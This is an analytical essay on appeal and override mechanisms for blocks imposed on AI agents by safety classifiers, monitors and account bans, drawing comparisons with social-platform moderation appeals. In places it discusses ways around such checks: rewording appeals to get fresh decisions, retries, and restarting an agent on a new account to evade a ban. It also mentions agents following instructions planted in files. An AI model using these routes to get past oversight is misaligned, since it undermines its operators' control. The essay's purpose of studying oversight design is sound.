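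Mails.ai stores the result for 24 hours, so sending the same appeal again returns the same answer. Without this, repeated appeals would be more likely to succeed. If a reviewer wrongly reverses one in ten correct blocks and its errors are independent, ten appeals for the same message would succeed at least once about 65% of the time. Changing a word each time gets a fresh decision, but a limit of ten appeals per workspace in 24 hours restricts this. Because the whole workspace shares the limit, one agent that appeals too often could use up every colleague's appeals for the day.

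Claude Code stores some decisions too. When the classifier refuses a network connection, the refusal stands for the rest of the turn, or for the rest of the run if nobody is present. The agent cannot appeal, so a single error can cut an unattended agent off all night from a server it needs. It is fairer to store the result of an appeal than the classifier's first decision.

The Mails.ai procedure takes no argument from the sender. The reviewer gets the same subject and body, which prevents an agent from arguing its way past the restriction but also keeps out relevant facts. Suppose a customer asked for a price list and the reply looks like a sales pitch. The customer's request would show that the block was a mistake, but the appeal has no field for it. A reference to the earlier message, which the service could look up itself, would help without letting the sender argue.

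The company calls its second reviewer "a different reader", and a change to OpenAI's Codex illustrates why that difference matters. On 9 July 2026 OpenAI released a version of Codex with a new prompt for the reviewer, and four days later it restored the old one, citing a "prompting regression". Vaughan's blog post *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (2026) links the change to refusals of ordinary uploads to private repositories. OpenAI's release note, as Vaughan quotes it, doesn't give that detail. A second review with the same faulty prompt would probably have upheld most of the same refusals. A reviewer applying the same policy with a separately written prompt might have reversed enough of them to alert OpenAI on the first day.

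### Which of these steps are appeals

Most responses to a blocked action in the coding tools are not appeals, because either nobody asks for a second judgement or no reviewer reconsiders the original block.

| Step | What it is | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's careful second check | Automatic review | It can clear the command, but nobody asks for it and it comes before the block |
| The agent tries a safer route | Retry | The first decision stands |
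| The agent repeats a deletion with the full path | Retry | The classifier judges a new, clearer command |
| The developer picks a denied action in Claude Code and has it retried | Override | The developer's permission replaces the classifier's decision |
| The developer names the branches in a new message | Override | The message adds permission that was missing before |
| The user sends feedback about a wrongful block | Report | The block stands, though Anthropic may improve the classifier |
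| "/approve" in Codex | Override with a second review | The reviewer considers the same action again, but with new permission |
| A second review at Mails.ai | Appeal | A different reviewer judges the same content under the same policy |

The "/approve" command is the hardest to classify as an appeal or an override. A reviewer looks at the same action again and can allow it, which is most of what an appeal requires. But the user has told the reviewer only that they want the action to go ahead, not why the first decision might be mistaken. As with any override, a successful retry doesn't show whether the block was wrong. Asking the user whether they think the reviewer was wrong or are accepting the risk would settle that in most cases.

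It is also a good model for an override. The user can't turn one approval into a standing exemption, and a reviewer can still stop a tired person from approving something disastrous. Claude Code's soft denies give more weight to a user's clear instruction. This is quicker but leaves more to the user's judgement.

The agent cannot start a review of a block in either coding tool. An operator could add this to Claude Code without waiting for Anthropic, because the tool can pass the exact details of every denial to a program the operator supplies. For the fourteen branches, the program could query the hosting service, then give a different model the results, the team's policy and the developer's original message. If that model reversed the block, the program could delete the branches itself, as long as each one was still at the commit the model had checked.

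## Restoring a withdrawn model or a banned account

When a provider moves an agent's work to a weaker model or closes the agent's account, it bases that decision partly on what it believes about the principal. The provider therefore often restores access through an identity check rather than an appeal.

### How OpenAI withdraws a model

Suppose the developer from the branch example asks the agent to list security holes in the company's own login page. The developer wants to fix them, but an attacker would want the same list. OpenAI introduced safeguards for such requests on 5 February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its safety framework.

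OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a monitor with two stages. A fast classifier picks out anything related to cybersecurity, and a slower model that reasons about the content then sorts it into classes. Three matter most:

- Low-risk dual-use work could in theory help an attacker but is plainly educational or legitimate. The model helps with it.
- High-risk dual-use work includes large-scale scanning and using agents to search for vulnerabilities. Logged-in users could do this by default, but those who did it often had to verify their identity to keep the capability.
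- Harmful actions, such as stealing credentials from somebody else's system, are forbidden to everyone.

OpenAI sends some high-risk traffic to a less capable model. It also records strikes against the user's account and, depending on the case, may warn the user, restrict the account's access to advanced cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. Staff review some of the most serious cases.

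The monitor is often wrong on hard cases. OpenAI tested it on deliberately difficult examples labelled by security experts. Only 37.1% of the user prompts and 24.1% of the model responses it flagged belonged to a restricted class. OpenAI accepted these errors to catch more dangerous requests. Testers who tried to get forbidden material past the monitor still found 132 cases it should have blocked. These tests don't give an error rate for ordinary traffic, but security staff routinely make borderline requests, so wrongful flags will tend to accumulate on their accounts. Reversing a flag should also remove the strike, or users could be banned for flags that were already overturned.

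Rerouting can also be hard to notice. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a Hacker News post, a paying Codex user reported that on 12 February the work had become slower and felt different, and that logging showed GPT-5.2 answering instead of GPT-5.3-Codex. The user later added that the problem had come back despite a completed identity check. That month, a fault in the safeguards had reportedly flagged some users who had done nothing suspicious, and OpenAI reportedly fixed it without requiring most of them to do anything. The complaints don't show how many people it affected. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a participant shared what appears to be a company message promising to notify users of rerouting. Some products now have such notices.

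For an agent, a silent switch can be worse than a refusal. The weaker model might search the login page, find nothing, and report that the page is safe. The agent probably wouldn't notice the switch. But in the log in the February post, each response includes the name of the model that wrote it, so the agent's software can compare that name with the model the developer asked for and stop the job if they differ.

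### Regaining access through Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched a way to regain these capabilities on the same day as the safeguards. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards might affect developers doing legitimate work while OpenAI was still adjusting them. In February, an individual mainly had to pass an identity check to regain access.

The scheme is now called Daybreak and requires considerably more. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) set out two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue relaxes the safeguards on general models for authorised defensive work, and Daybreak Red adds specialised models for people who develop and test attacks with permission. By early September the scheme covered thousands of users in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*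 (2026).

Under the current rules in OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, an individual needs a paid plan, extra account security and at least one physical security key, and must then pass identity verification. Applicants under 18 are ineligible, and the scheme isn't available in every region. Meeting these requirements doesn't guarantee approval, because OpenAI also weighs the intended use, the risk and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, applicants may have to describe their organisation's security capabilities and the defensive work they plan to do. Organisations go through a separate process.

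An approval covers only a particular person or service, workspace or project, model and product. With some models, the agent's software must also include the Daybreak setting in every API request, or the standard safeguards apply. An approved company can therefore run into blocks that look wrongful but result from a missing setting. An appeal procedure should check for this first, much as Mails.ai tells a sender that the service never refused the message.

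Blue approval also leaves the model's trained refusals in place. OpenAI tested how often its models complete advanced requests, such as developing exploit chains (attacks that combine several flaws). GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with the standard safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available under Red, completed 95.0%. Blue may make a much larger difference in the everyday defensive work it is meant for, which the test leaves out.

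Verification can also go wrong. OpenAI's guide acknowledges a technical fault in the process, for which the company apologised, and says the company removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected. Those users could reapply under the current requirements, with no guarantee of regaining access. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user reported losing approved access on 19 August and then seeing a message that the account might be ineligible. OpenAI's support staff can't override a verification result or explain the checks behind it.

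Some of the affected accounts may never have qualified, in which case removing their access was correct. But people who did qualify had to prove it again because of somebody else's mistake. If the reports are right, OpenAI handled the February fault better, because it corrected the error for most users at once.

### What identity checks and appeals each miss

Verification establishes who the principal is, and an appeal establishes whether a particular block was right. Which of the two a user needs depends on the case:

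| Case | Was the block right? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| A developer repairs a login page, and the monitor mistakes the work for an attack | No | An appeal. Verification may bring the model back, but nobody corrects the mistake |
| A security tester regularly searches the employer's systems for flaws and has never verified | Yes, because the policy requires frequent users to verify | Verification. An appeal should fail |
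| A verified tester sends an ordinary defensive request and still gets a refusal | No, if the approval covers that model and project | An appeal |
| A verified user wants help stealing a stranger's passwords | Yes | Neither |

In the first case, the developer needs a security key and some personal documents to get past a classifier error through verification. OpenAI confirms that the developer is a real person, which was never in doubt, but gets no record of a wrongful block. Someone who is 17 or lives in an ineligible country cannot regain access through verification, however innocent the request.

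A verified company's agent can still misread its task or follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a file, so knowing who the principal is doesn't reveal what the agent is doing. OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse, and it encourages Daybreak customers to keep Auto-review on.

A reviewer hearing an appeal over a blocked request to scan a server usually can't tell from the text who owns the server, so the reviewer still needs evidence of identity and authorisation. A successful appeal also lifts only one block. A tester who does the same kind of work every day would have to win the same appeal every day, unless OpenAI corrected the classifier after each reversal. For regular security work, verifying testers in advance is clearly the better remedy, with appeals for the mistakes that remain.

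OpenAI offers something close to an appeal. A Daybreak user can contact support if the safeguards block a clearly defensive request. For companies that use its models through the API, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that suspicious activity above a certain threshold can lead to a temporary loss of access. Its one-sentence "Appeals" section tells customers to contact support if they believe the restriction is a mistake and need access back "before the 7-day period ends". The section names no reviewer, standard or deadline for an answer. The missing deadline matters most, because a decision made after the seven days would come too late to help the customer.

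Under the same rules, a company can limit the damage beforehand by attaching a separate identifier to each end user's requests. OpenAI may then cut off only the user concerned, after warnings and a human review. Without identifiers, the whole organisation can lose access because of one user's behaviour.

### Anthropic's bans, appeals and reversals

Account bans have a more conventional appeal route, and Anthropic publishes figures on how often people use it. The first figures, released in February 2025, cover the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025). The latest, released in July 2026, run to the end of June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

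| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Appeals as a share of bans | Overturns as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

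The last column only approximates an overturn rate, because Anthropic counts appeals filed rather than appeals decided. Some of the reversals in early 2026 may be from appeals filed in late 2025, and some appeals filed in June were probably still undecided.

It is tempting to read the table as showing that 10.6% of Anthropic's bans are mistakes, or that hardly any are because so few people complain. Neither follows. The 42,000 reversals amount to 0.37% of all bans, but the share of wrongful bans also depends on how many wrongly banned people never appealed. Suppose for the moment that reviewers make no mistakes:

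- If every wrongly banned user appealed, there were 42,000 wrongful bans, or 0.37% of the total.
- If half of them appealed, there were 84,000, or 0.7%.
- If one in twenty appealed, there were 840,000, or 7.4%.

All three fit the published figures. People who appeal also differ from those who don't, so their success rate can't be applied to everyone else. Somebody who opens a thousand accounts to send spam will probably replace a banned one instead of appealing, and because Anthropic counts accounts rather than people, a few such users could have opened a large share of the 11.4 million.

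Reviewers sometimes reverse rightful bans, but the figures put a rough limit on how often. As long as reviewers are at least as likely to reverse a wrongful ban as a rightful one, the chance that they reverse a rightful one, f, can't be higher than the share of all appeals that succeed. In the second half of 2025 that share was 3.3%, well below the 10% that the earlier calculations assumed for f. If f was no higher than 3.3% in 2026, at most about 13,000 of the 42,000 reversals were mistaken, and at least 29,000 people got back accounts that they should never have lost. These limits may not hold if Anthropic became more lenient in 2026 or changed how it decides appeals.

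### What might explain the jump in 2026

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose about eightfold while reversals rose about 25-fold, so the share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled. User growth would raise all three counts, but wouldn't by itself explain the higher success rate.

A single faulty detection rule could explain the rise in successful appeals. If 3.3% of appeals had succeeded, as before, Anthropic would have reversed about 13,000 bans, about 29,000 fewer than it did. A rule that banned about 30,000 legitimate accounts could account for the whole difference if all the owners appealed and won. Those appeals would have raised the share of bans that people contest by only a quarter of a percentage point, too little to stand out in the table. So the rise could have come from errors in a single week, and doesn't have to mean that Anthropic's bans became less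 accurate in general.

The grounds for bans have widened too. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described bans for breaking its Usage Policy, which covers what people may do with Claude. By January 2026, Anthropic (2026) also listed breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on supported regions. A ban over location may be easier to disprove than one over misuse, because it depends on where somebody was. But the wider list already applied to the figures for late 2025, when few appeals succeeded. It could therefore explain the jump only if Anthropic enforced the newer grounds much more heavily in 2026.

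Reviewers may also have become better at spotting mistakes, or more willing to give people the benefit of the doubt. Anthropic could distinguish between these explanations by publishing the figures by month and by reason for the ban. It could estimate the share of wrongful bans by having reviewers examine a random sample of bans that nobody appealed.

### Appeal forms and what they let a user say

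A banned Claude user has to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form, according to an Anthropic help page, so the login keeps working after all other access is withdrawn. If Anthropic has paused an organisation over unusual activity, a member whose own account is in good standing can press "Request a review" to have staff reconsider the pause. Anthropic warns on the page that replies are taking longer than normal. For a company whose agents have all stopped, that delay may matter more than the quality of the decision.

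Google's procedure appears to have given users much less room to appeal. In *False Positive ToS Restriction Appeal*, a post on Google's developer forum, a paying customer described losing access to the company's coding tools, Antigravity and Gemini CLI, over an alleged breach of the terms of service. The customer suspected that an automated sweep for outside agent software had mistaken several manually run command-line sessions for automation. As evidence, the post included the output of commands that searched for OpenClaw and a similar program and found neither.

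The customer said the official "amnesty appeal form" had a checkbox and no field for an explanation. The customer tried to send logs through the coding tool's feedback window instead, but the restriction blocked the upload. Access later came back, apparently with no reason given. This is one person's account, and it doesn't establish whether the original restriction was a mistake.

The design is flawed even if the customer was at fault, because a single checkbox lets a user ask for access or promise to behave, but not dispute what happened. That suits people who did use forbidden software and are willing to stop, and it takes almost no staff time. For someone who never used it, ticking the box may look like a confession. Google can't tell the two groups apart afterwards, so if it restores access to both, it can't use the number of reinstatements to estimate how often its checks were wrong.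 A second box reading "I did not do this", with space for evidence, would fix much of the problem. Users also need a way to submit that evidence without using the service the provider has just switched off.

### What happens to the agent

An agent that runs on a provider's model needs the account at every step, because its software sends the model a record of the work so far and the model sends back the next command. Once the provider closes the account, the next request fails and the agent stops. If it has already deleted six of the fourteen branches, the other eight remain, and it can't write the note listing the branches it had checked.

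The agent's last commands and any files it changed are still on the developer's machine or in the shared repository. Records that the provider holds may be harder to recover. Anthropic lets banned users on individual plans export their data, but may limit the export depending on the violation. That can leave a user without the conversation that would show the ban was a mistake.

The agent can't file an appeal either, because no model is left to write it. Restarting the same agent on a new account would be a retry, and the provider could reasonably treat it as an attempt to evade the ban. Even giving agents their own right of appeal would achieve nothing here unless the provider kept a copy running to file the appeal.

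An agent running on another company's model could still read the saved record of the session, find the request that probably triggered the flag, and draft an appeal for the developer to check and submit. It would know only what that record contains, so the appeal would be limited by what the developer's company saved outside the account.

OpenAI's guide to disputed safety messages asks for information that is useful to save: the exact model name, the full error message, the request's identifier and time, a short description of the task with sensitive details removed, and whether the user owns the systems involved or has permission to test them. Ordinary software can record the first three automatically with every request. The developer has to supply the description and the proof of permission, which is easiest before the agent starts.

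## Learning from appeals on social platforms

AI providers publish little about the appeals they decide. Even Anthropic's counts of banned accounts only approximate the overturn rate, the share of decided appeals in which the reviewer reverses the block. Social platforms handle far more appeals, and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires them to publish the results. Classifiers also make many of the platforms' moderation decisions, so these decisions resemble the blocks on agents. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, found that about 91% of the moderation decisions TikTok filed with the EU in late 2025 were fully automated.

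### Complaints to the platforms themselves

In the two years after the DSA took full effect, users challenged 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' internal complaint systems, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million.

More recent reports point to a higher share. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the figures that the largest platforms reported for the second half of 2025. The platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints for which they disclosed an outcome. The reporting rules changed in July 2025, so the two shares may not be strictly comparable. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* links to a newer round of reports from August 2026 for readers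 who need current figures.

Reversal rates on individual platforms differed widely from the average. The shopping site SHEIN reversed its original decision in 93.5% of the complaints it decided and Google Shopping in 90.3%, while YouTube did so in 9.6%. TikTok, which received 15.4 million complaints, had a reversal rate of 46.2%. Google Search received 17.8 million complaints and published no outcomes.

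Reversal rates for shops may be so high because a seller can get a listing back by supplying a missing document. If so, many of those reversals happen because the seller fixed the listing, not because the block was a mistake.

The platforms' own accuracy figures suggest that TikTok is wrong less often than YouTube, which contradicts the conclusion that TikTok is wrong about half the time and YouTube hardly ever. The platforms report the precision of their automated systems, which is the share of flagged items that really break the rules. If those systems' flags are representative of all the platform's blocks, precision is p in the earlier calculations, the share of blocks that are rightful. The table combines the precision and the number of actions from Trujillo and colleagues with the complaints from Maynard.

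| Second half of 2025 | TikTok | YouTube, including ads | Snapchat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions the platform took on its own initiative under its own rules | 258.7 million | 78.2 million | 19.8 million |
| Complaints | 15.4 million | 7.0 million | 0.13 million |
| Complaints as a share of actions | 6.0% | 9.0% | 0.7% |
| Share of complaints that led to a reversal | 46.2% | 9.6% | 11.8% |
| Reversals as a share of actions | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.08% |
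| Share of wrongful actions implied by the platform's precision | 2.4% | 7.5% | 6.0% |

YouTube reports making mistakes about three times as often as TikTok, but it reverses its decision in response to a share of complaints only about a fifth as large as TikTok's. If the reported figures are accurate, complaints led to corrections of about one in nine of YouTube's mistakes and about one in 77 of Snapchat's.

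These figures shouldn't be taken entirely at face value. TikTok appears to have reversed more actions than it got wrong, which is possible only because the rows cover at least partly different things. Precision describes only the automated systems, and some complaints come from people who reported a post that the platform left up. Trujillo and colleagues also found problems in the data of all eight platforms they examined. TikTok gave the EU two different totals for the same actions, 258.7 million in its report and 169.2 million in a public database. YouTube reported that its systems catch about 0.15% of forbidden user content, which is hard to believe.

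So the table can't rank the platforms by accuracy. It does show that an overturn rate is a poor measure of the number of mistakes. YouTube's rate may be low partly because it receives so many hopeless complaints. In the same half-year, it imposed 1.5 million suspensions for complaints it considered manifestly unfounded, more than 90% of all such suspensions Maynard counted.

### Two platforms with the same number of errors

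Suppose two platforms each block a million posts, 50,000 of them wrongly, and the reviewers who hear appeals never make a mistake. Platform A requires a long appeal form, so few people appeal unless they are sure of their case. Platform B lets people appeal with one tap.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful blocks | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Share of wrongful blocks that people appeal | 40% | 60% |
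| Share of rightful blocks that people appeal | 2% | 30% |
| Total appeals | 39,000 | 315,000 |
| Reversals | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Overturn rate | 51% | 9.5% |

Both platforms make the same number of mistakes. Platform B corrects one and a half times as many of them as Platform A, but its reviewers have to read eight times as many appeals. A newspaper comparing only the overturn rates would probably call Platform A careless, because a larger share of its appeals succeed.

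In the earlier notation, where w is the share of blocks that are wrongful, a and b are the appeal rates for wrongful and rightful blocks, and r and f are the chances of reversal for each, the overturn rate is

(war + (1 − w)bf) / (wa + (1 − w)b).

A platform publishes its overturn rate, but outsiders have to guess the five unknowns that produce it. A rate of 51% could come from a platform that makes few errors and whose users appeal selectively, or from one that makes many errors and whose users all appeal.

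As with Anthropic's bans, the people who appeal aren't a random sample. They tend to be more certain that they did nothing wrong or to have more to lose, like a seller whose income depends on a listing.

Overturn rates also depend on what a company counts as an appeal. *Appeals by Reporters*, from Tumblr and WordPress.com owner Automattic, gives figures for people who had reported something and then challenged the company's response. Of 153 such appeals, 144 were invalid because they didn't contest an earlier decision. The company rejected eight and approved one, so the overturn rate is 11%, or under 1% if the invalid appeals are included.

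### When the platform doesn't answer

The DSA also lets users take a dispute to an independent out-of-court body under Article 21, but hardly anyone does. Maynard found 14,989 such disputes across the largest platforms in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that the platforms decided. Of the 7,770 disputes that reached a decision, 85.5% went against the platform.

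Maynard suggests two possible reasons: only strong cases may get that far, or the platforms' internal review may favor the platform too much. The records of one of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, suggest a third reason, which is that it usually doesn't get to see what the platform blocked.

Appeals Centre Europe covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. It asks the platform for the disputed content, and if nothing arrives within 30 days it may decide for the user by default. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026, when it received more than 24,000 disputes. About 12,400 were within its remit and contained enough information, and by the end of March it had decided some 10,300:

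| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Upheld the platform after reviewing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Overturned the platform after reviewing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Decided for the user by default | 7,378 | 72% |

The platforms lost 88% of all cases, close to the figure that Maynard found across all out-of-court bodies, but only 59% of those in which a reviewer examined the content. Only the second figure is evidence of whether the platforms were right. The Commission's figure for an earlier period, the first half of 2025, was lower still. Out-of-court bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in those six months and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

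A platform that doesn't send the content isn't admitting an error. According to Appeals Centre Europe, platforms sometimes say that they can't find it or that a suspension for repeated violations falls outside Article 21. YouTube told Courthouse News that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards it needed to share users' data. YouTube and the centre have since signed an agreement, and YouTube has begun to send material.

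Even the 59% combines two different kinds of dispute. In more than 2,100 of the roughly 2,900 decisions on content, the user complained about something the platform had left up. Those users objected to the platform's failure to act, so their complaints are not comparable to appeals against a block. The centre overturned the platform in 63% of them. The figure was 52% for posts that a platform had removed and 35% for suspended accounts, although the centre reviewed fewer than 150 suspensions. For removals and suspensions combined, the overturn rate was a little under half.

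Selection also affects these figures. Three organisations that campaign against hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the disputes in which the centre reviewed content, over a third of the total, and won 68% of them. They wanted the posts taken down, but they were also collecting evidence of what platforms miss, so they had good reason to pick clear violations.

The results varied by rule. Under the rules on restricted goods and services, the centre overturned 65 of 100 removals but none of the 19 decisions to leave something up, so platforms seem to enforce these rules too strictly. For hate speech, it overturned a larger share of decisions to leave content up (70%) than of removals (45%). Someone running a classifier for agents would learn from appeals alone about the actions it blocked, but not about those it wrongly allowed.

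### Delay, cost and decisions without force

The service is free for users, and under Article 21 the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins. The main drawback for users is the wait for a decision, which averaged 65 days and ranged from about two weeks to three months. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025) had said that the average was already down to a few weeks, against the 90 days that the law normally allows. Demand has since grown, and the centre received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025.

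A user who wins may still get nothing, because the decision doesn't bind the platform. In March 2025 a Romanian user contested the suspension of a TikTok account for hate speech. TikTok supplied the post in May, the centre found that it attacked no protected group, and TikTok followed the centre's recommendation to restore the post and remove the strike from the account. But the centre issued more than 1,000 decisions on the three organisations' disputes and knows of only a handful that a platform carried out.

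A review like this is not quite an appeal in the sense used here, because the reviewer cannot reverse the block. The weakness is most serious for closed accounts, which were the subject of 44% of eligible disputes. Meta sent the content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. The rest could end only in a default decision in the user's favor, which gives Meta no information about what it got wrong. Appeals Centre Europe reports that frustrated users write to it every week.

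Some people get their accounts back outside the appeals process. In July 2025 the BBC reported on three people whom Instagram had wrongly accused of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation and banned. Meta restored their accounts after the BBC raised the cases with Meta's press office. Most people can't get a journalist to intervene, so they still need a working appeals process.

### Meta's Oversight Board

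The decisions of Meta's Oversight Board do bind the company. Meta set up the board and funds it through a trust. The board judges whether Meta's decisions on posts fit the company's own policies, values and human rights commitments, and it chooses which cases to hear. In 2022 it received nearly 1.3 million appeals and published 12 decisions, nine of which overturned Meta's original decision, according to its annual report. It has since decided more cases a year, but still hears only a tiny share of the appeals it receives.

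The Board looks for difficult cases that affect many people, so we can infer almost nothing about Meta's ordinary decisions from its three reversals in four. The cases in which Meta reverses itself before the Board rules are more instructive. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* describes "summary" decisions, which analyse posts on which Meta changed its mind after the Board picked the case. Meta found these mistakes by looking again properly, without an outside ruling, and an internal complaint should have been enough to make it do so.

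Oversight Board review is far more expensive than a retry that takes two minutes. Meta put a further $150 million into the Board's trust in 2022. If that lasted ten years and the Board decided 100 cases a year, each case would cost $150,000. But some of the money also pays for the Board's recommendations, which may matter more than its rulings because changing a rule or classifier also helps users who never appealed, while a ruling restores one post.

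The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts more than 300 recommendations since January 2021, 74% of which Meta has implemented or made progress on. "Progress" is a broad category, but the Board requires proof from Meta before it counts a recommendation as implemented. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by December 2025, according to its own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). The Board has also begun its first review of how Meta disables accounts, an area where the company has shared very little with Appeals Centre Europe.

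### AppealMod and the cost of filing

A field experiment on Reddit tested the effect of changing only the effort required to appeal. Reddit's volunteer moderators can ban users from their communities, and they read the appeals themselves, including the abusive ones. In *AppealMod*, Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) describe a system they designed with moderators that asks banned users for more information before any moderator reads their appeal. The researchers ran it for four months in a community of more than 29 million users, with a randomly chosen control group that appealed in the usual way.

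Most people in the group with the extra step never completed it. Moderators saw only 30% of the initial appeals in that group, and less than 10% of those with toxic wording. Yet they granted roughly as many appeals as in the control group.

The example of Platforms A and B also applies within a single community. Suppose moderators used to grant ten of every 100 appeals. If the extra step reduced those 100 appeals to 30 and moderators still granted ten, the overturn rate would rise from 10% to 33%, even though they banned people exactly as before.

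The experiment is good evidence that asking users for a little effort can remove most of the moderators' workload without a large loss of successful appeals. It is weaker evidence that nobody with a good case gave up, because the extra questions may have helped some users explain themselves and win while other deserving users dropped out, and these effects could cancel out in the number of successful appeals. A granted appeal also doesn't prove that the ban was wrong, because a moderator may forgive someone who apologises.

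Atreja and colleagues changed both the effort of appealing and the information that moderators received at the same time. Meta's appeals may not have given reviewers enough information. In October 2025 the European Commission made a preliminary finding that Meta's appeals system broke the DSA, as reported in Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. The Commission objected that users could not explain why they disagreed with a decision or supply evidence. Meta denies a breach. A form without room for evidence, like Google's single checkbox, is quick to fill in but gives the reviewer little more to go on than the classifier had.

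### Whether an appeal makes a decision seem fairer

*"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) compared several ways of appealing automated moderation decisions with having no appeal, in an online experiment. None of the appeal designs did better than no appeal on how fair, accountable and trustworthy participants found the decision, or on how much control they felt they had. Designers often expect that a chance to object will also make people who lose more willing to accept the result, but this experiment did not support that.

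Participants' appeals help to explain this. Many disputed the decision itself, but they also objected to the platform policing content at all, to its leaving the job to software, and to the system's inconsistency. A reviewer who can only decide whether a post broke a rule cannot address these complaints. A reviewer with the same limit at an airline could not address a customer's complaint that a ban on agents is unreasonable.

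Later studies are more favorable to appeals. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, gave 267 people a scenario in which software decides on a loan. They found that being able to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, but found no evidence that human oversight did. However, when Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022) had participants choose between review procedures in *What's the Appeal?*, participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result.

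The different settings may explain some of the disagreement. People generally accept that a bank has to decide who gets a loan, but many don't accept that Facebook should decide what they may post. If that is the reason, appeals would improve users' opinion of a classifier more when they support its purpose. Developers probably want protection from an agent that deletes the wrong branches, so the loan study may be the better guide. However, nobody appears to have run such an experiment with people who use agents.

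### What carries over to agents

The selection problem applies fully to agents, and in one respect it is worse. People's tendency to appeal probably changes slowly, but an agent's depends on its training and prompt, both of which can change overnight. In the earlier example, 31% of the agents' appeals had merit. If the company switches to a model that appeals everything, that share falls to 10%. A manager looking at the overturn rate might think that the classifier had improved or the reviewer had become stricter, when neither had changed.

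Unlike a social platform, an operator of agents can also make every agent appeal. If the software files an appeal against every block for a week, selection no longer affects the result, and an accurate reviewer's overturn rate equals the share of blocks that are wrongful. If there are too many blocks to review, a random sample of 400 would estimate that share to within about five percentage points. The reviewer would need to be able to check facts such as whether the team has merged a branch, or the result would mostly measure the reviewer's mistakes.

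AppealMod's filter depends on people getting bored or deciding that appealing isn't worth the trouble. An agent can answer ten extra questions in a few seconds and will do so as readily for a hopeless appeal as for a good one, so requiring effort won't separate the two. Asking for information is still useful if the reviewer can check the answers. Agents sometimes fail to use a channel, as Qwen3-Coder-30B did in the study by Chen and colleagues, but nothing suggests that this happens mainly when the agent is in the wrong.

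Discouragement matters when a person has to file the appeal, as the principal does when a provider closes an account or a bank turns an agent away. Principals will give up at about the same point as other people. A form that takes an hour may be a reasonable filter for a company whose agents have all stopped, but far too much for a freelancer who has lost one tool. A lack of appeals from principals is therefore poor evidence that such blocks are right.

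Perceived fairness also matters only for humans. There is no reason to design appeals to make an agent feel heard, unless agents turn out to have interests of the kind discussed earlier. A developer's opinion does matter, because a frustrated developer can switch the classifier off. Reversing a restriction quickly might prevent that, but Vaccaro and colleagues' result gives reason to doubt that an appeal button that rarely changes anything would.

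Any appeals procedure for agents needs a default decision for cases where the reviewer never gets the evidence or never replies. Appeals Centre Europe can decide for the user by default because its decisions aren't binding. If a binding review allowed the agent's action on the fourteen branches whenever the repository failed to respond, an agent could win by appealing during an outage. For single actions, the block should stand, and the record should show that no one decided the appeal. The case for the opposite rule is stronger when an account has been closed. If a provider had to restore access after a fixed period unless it had examined the appeal, it couldn't win by staying silent. This rule would need an exception for accounts suspected of serious attacks.

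## Preventing abuse of the appeal channel

Appealing takes people time and money, which keeps many weak cases away from reviewers. Steven Shavell, a professor of law and economics at Harvard, made this burden central to his theory of appeals. The theory explains why appeals can be a cheap way to correct mistakes, and why they may not be when the appellant is an AI agent.

### Shavell's model and the cost of appealing

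*The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) argues that people who lose a case often know something about whether the court got it wrong. Letting them decide whether to appeal can put that knowledge to use, and the higher court then examines only some cases. This may cost less than making every trial more careful. For agents, the equivalent of a more careful trial is a better classifier. A classifier has to judge every action, while a reviewer judges only the disputed blocks.

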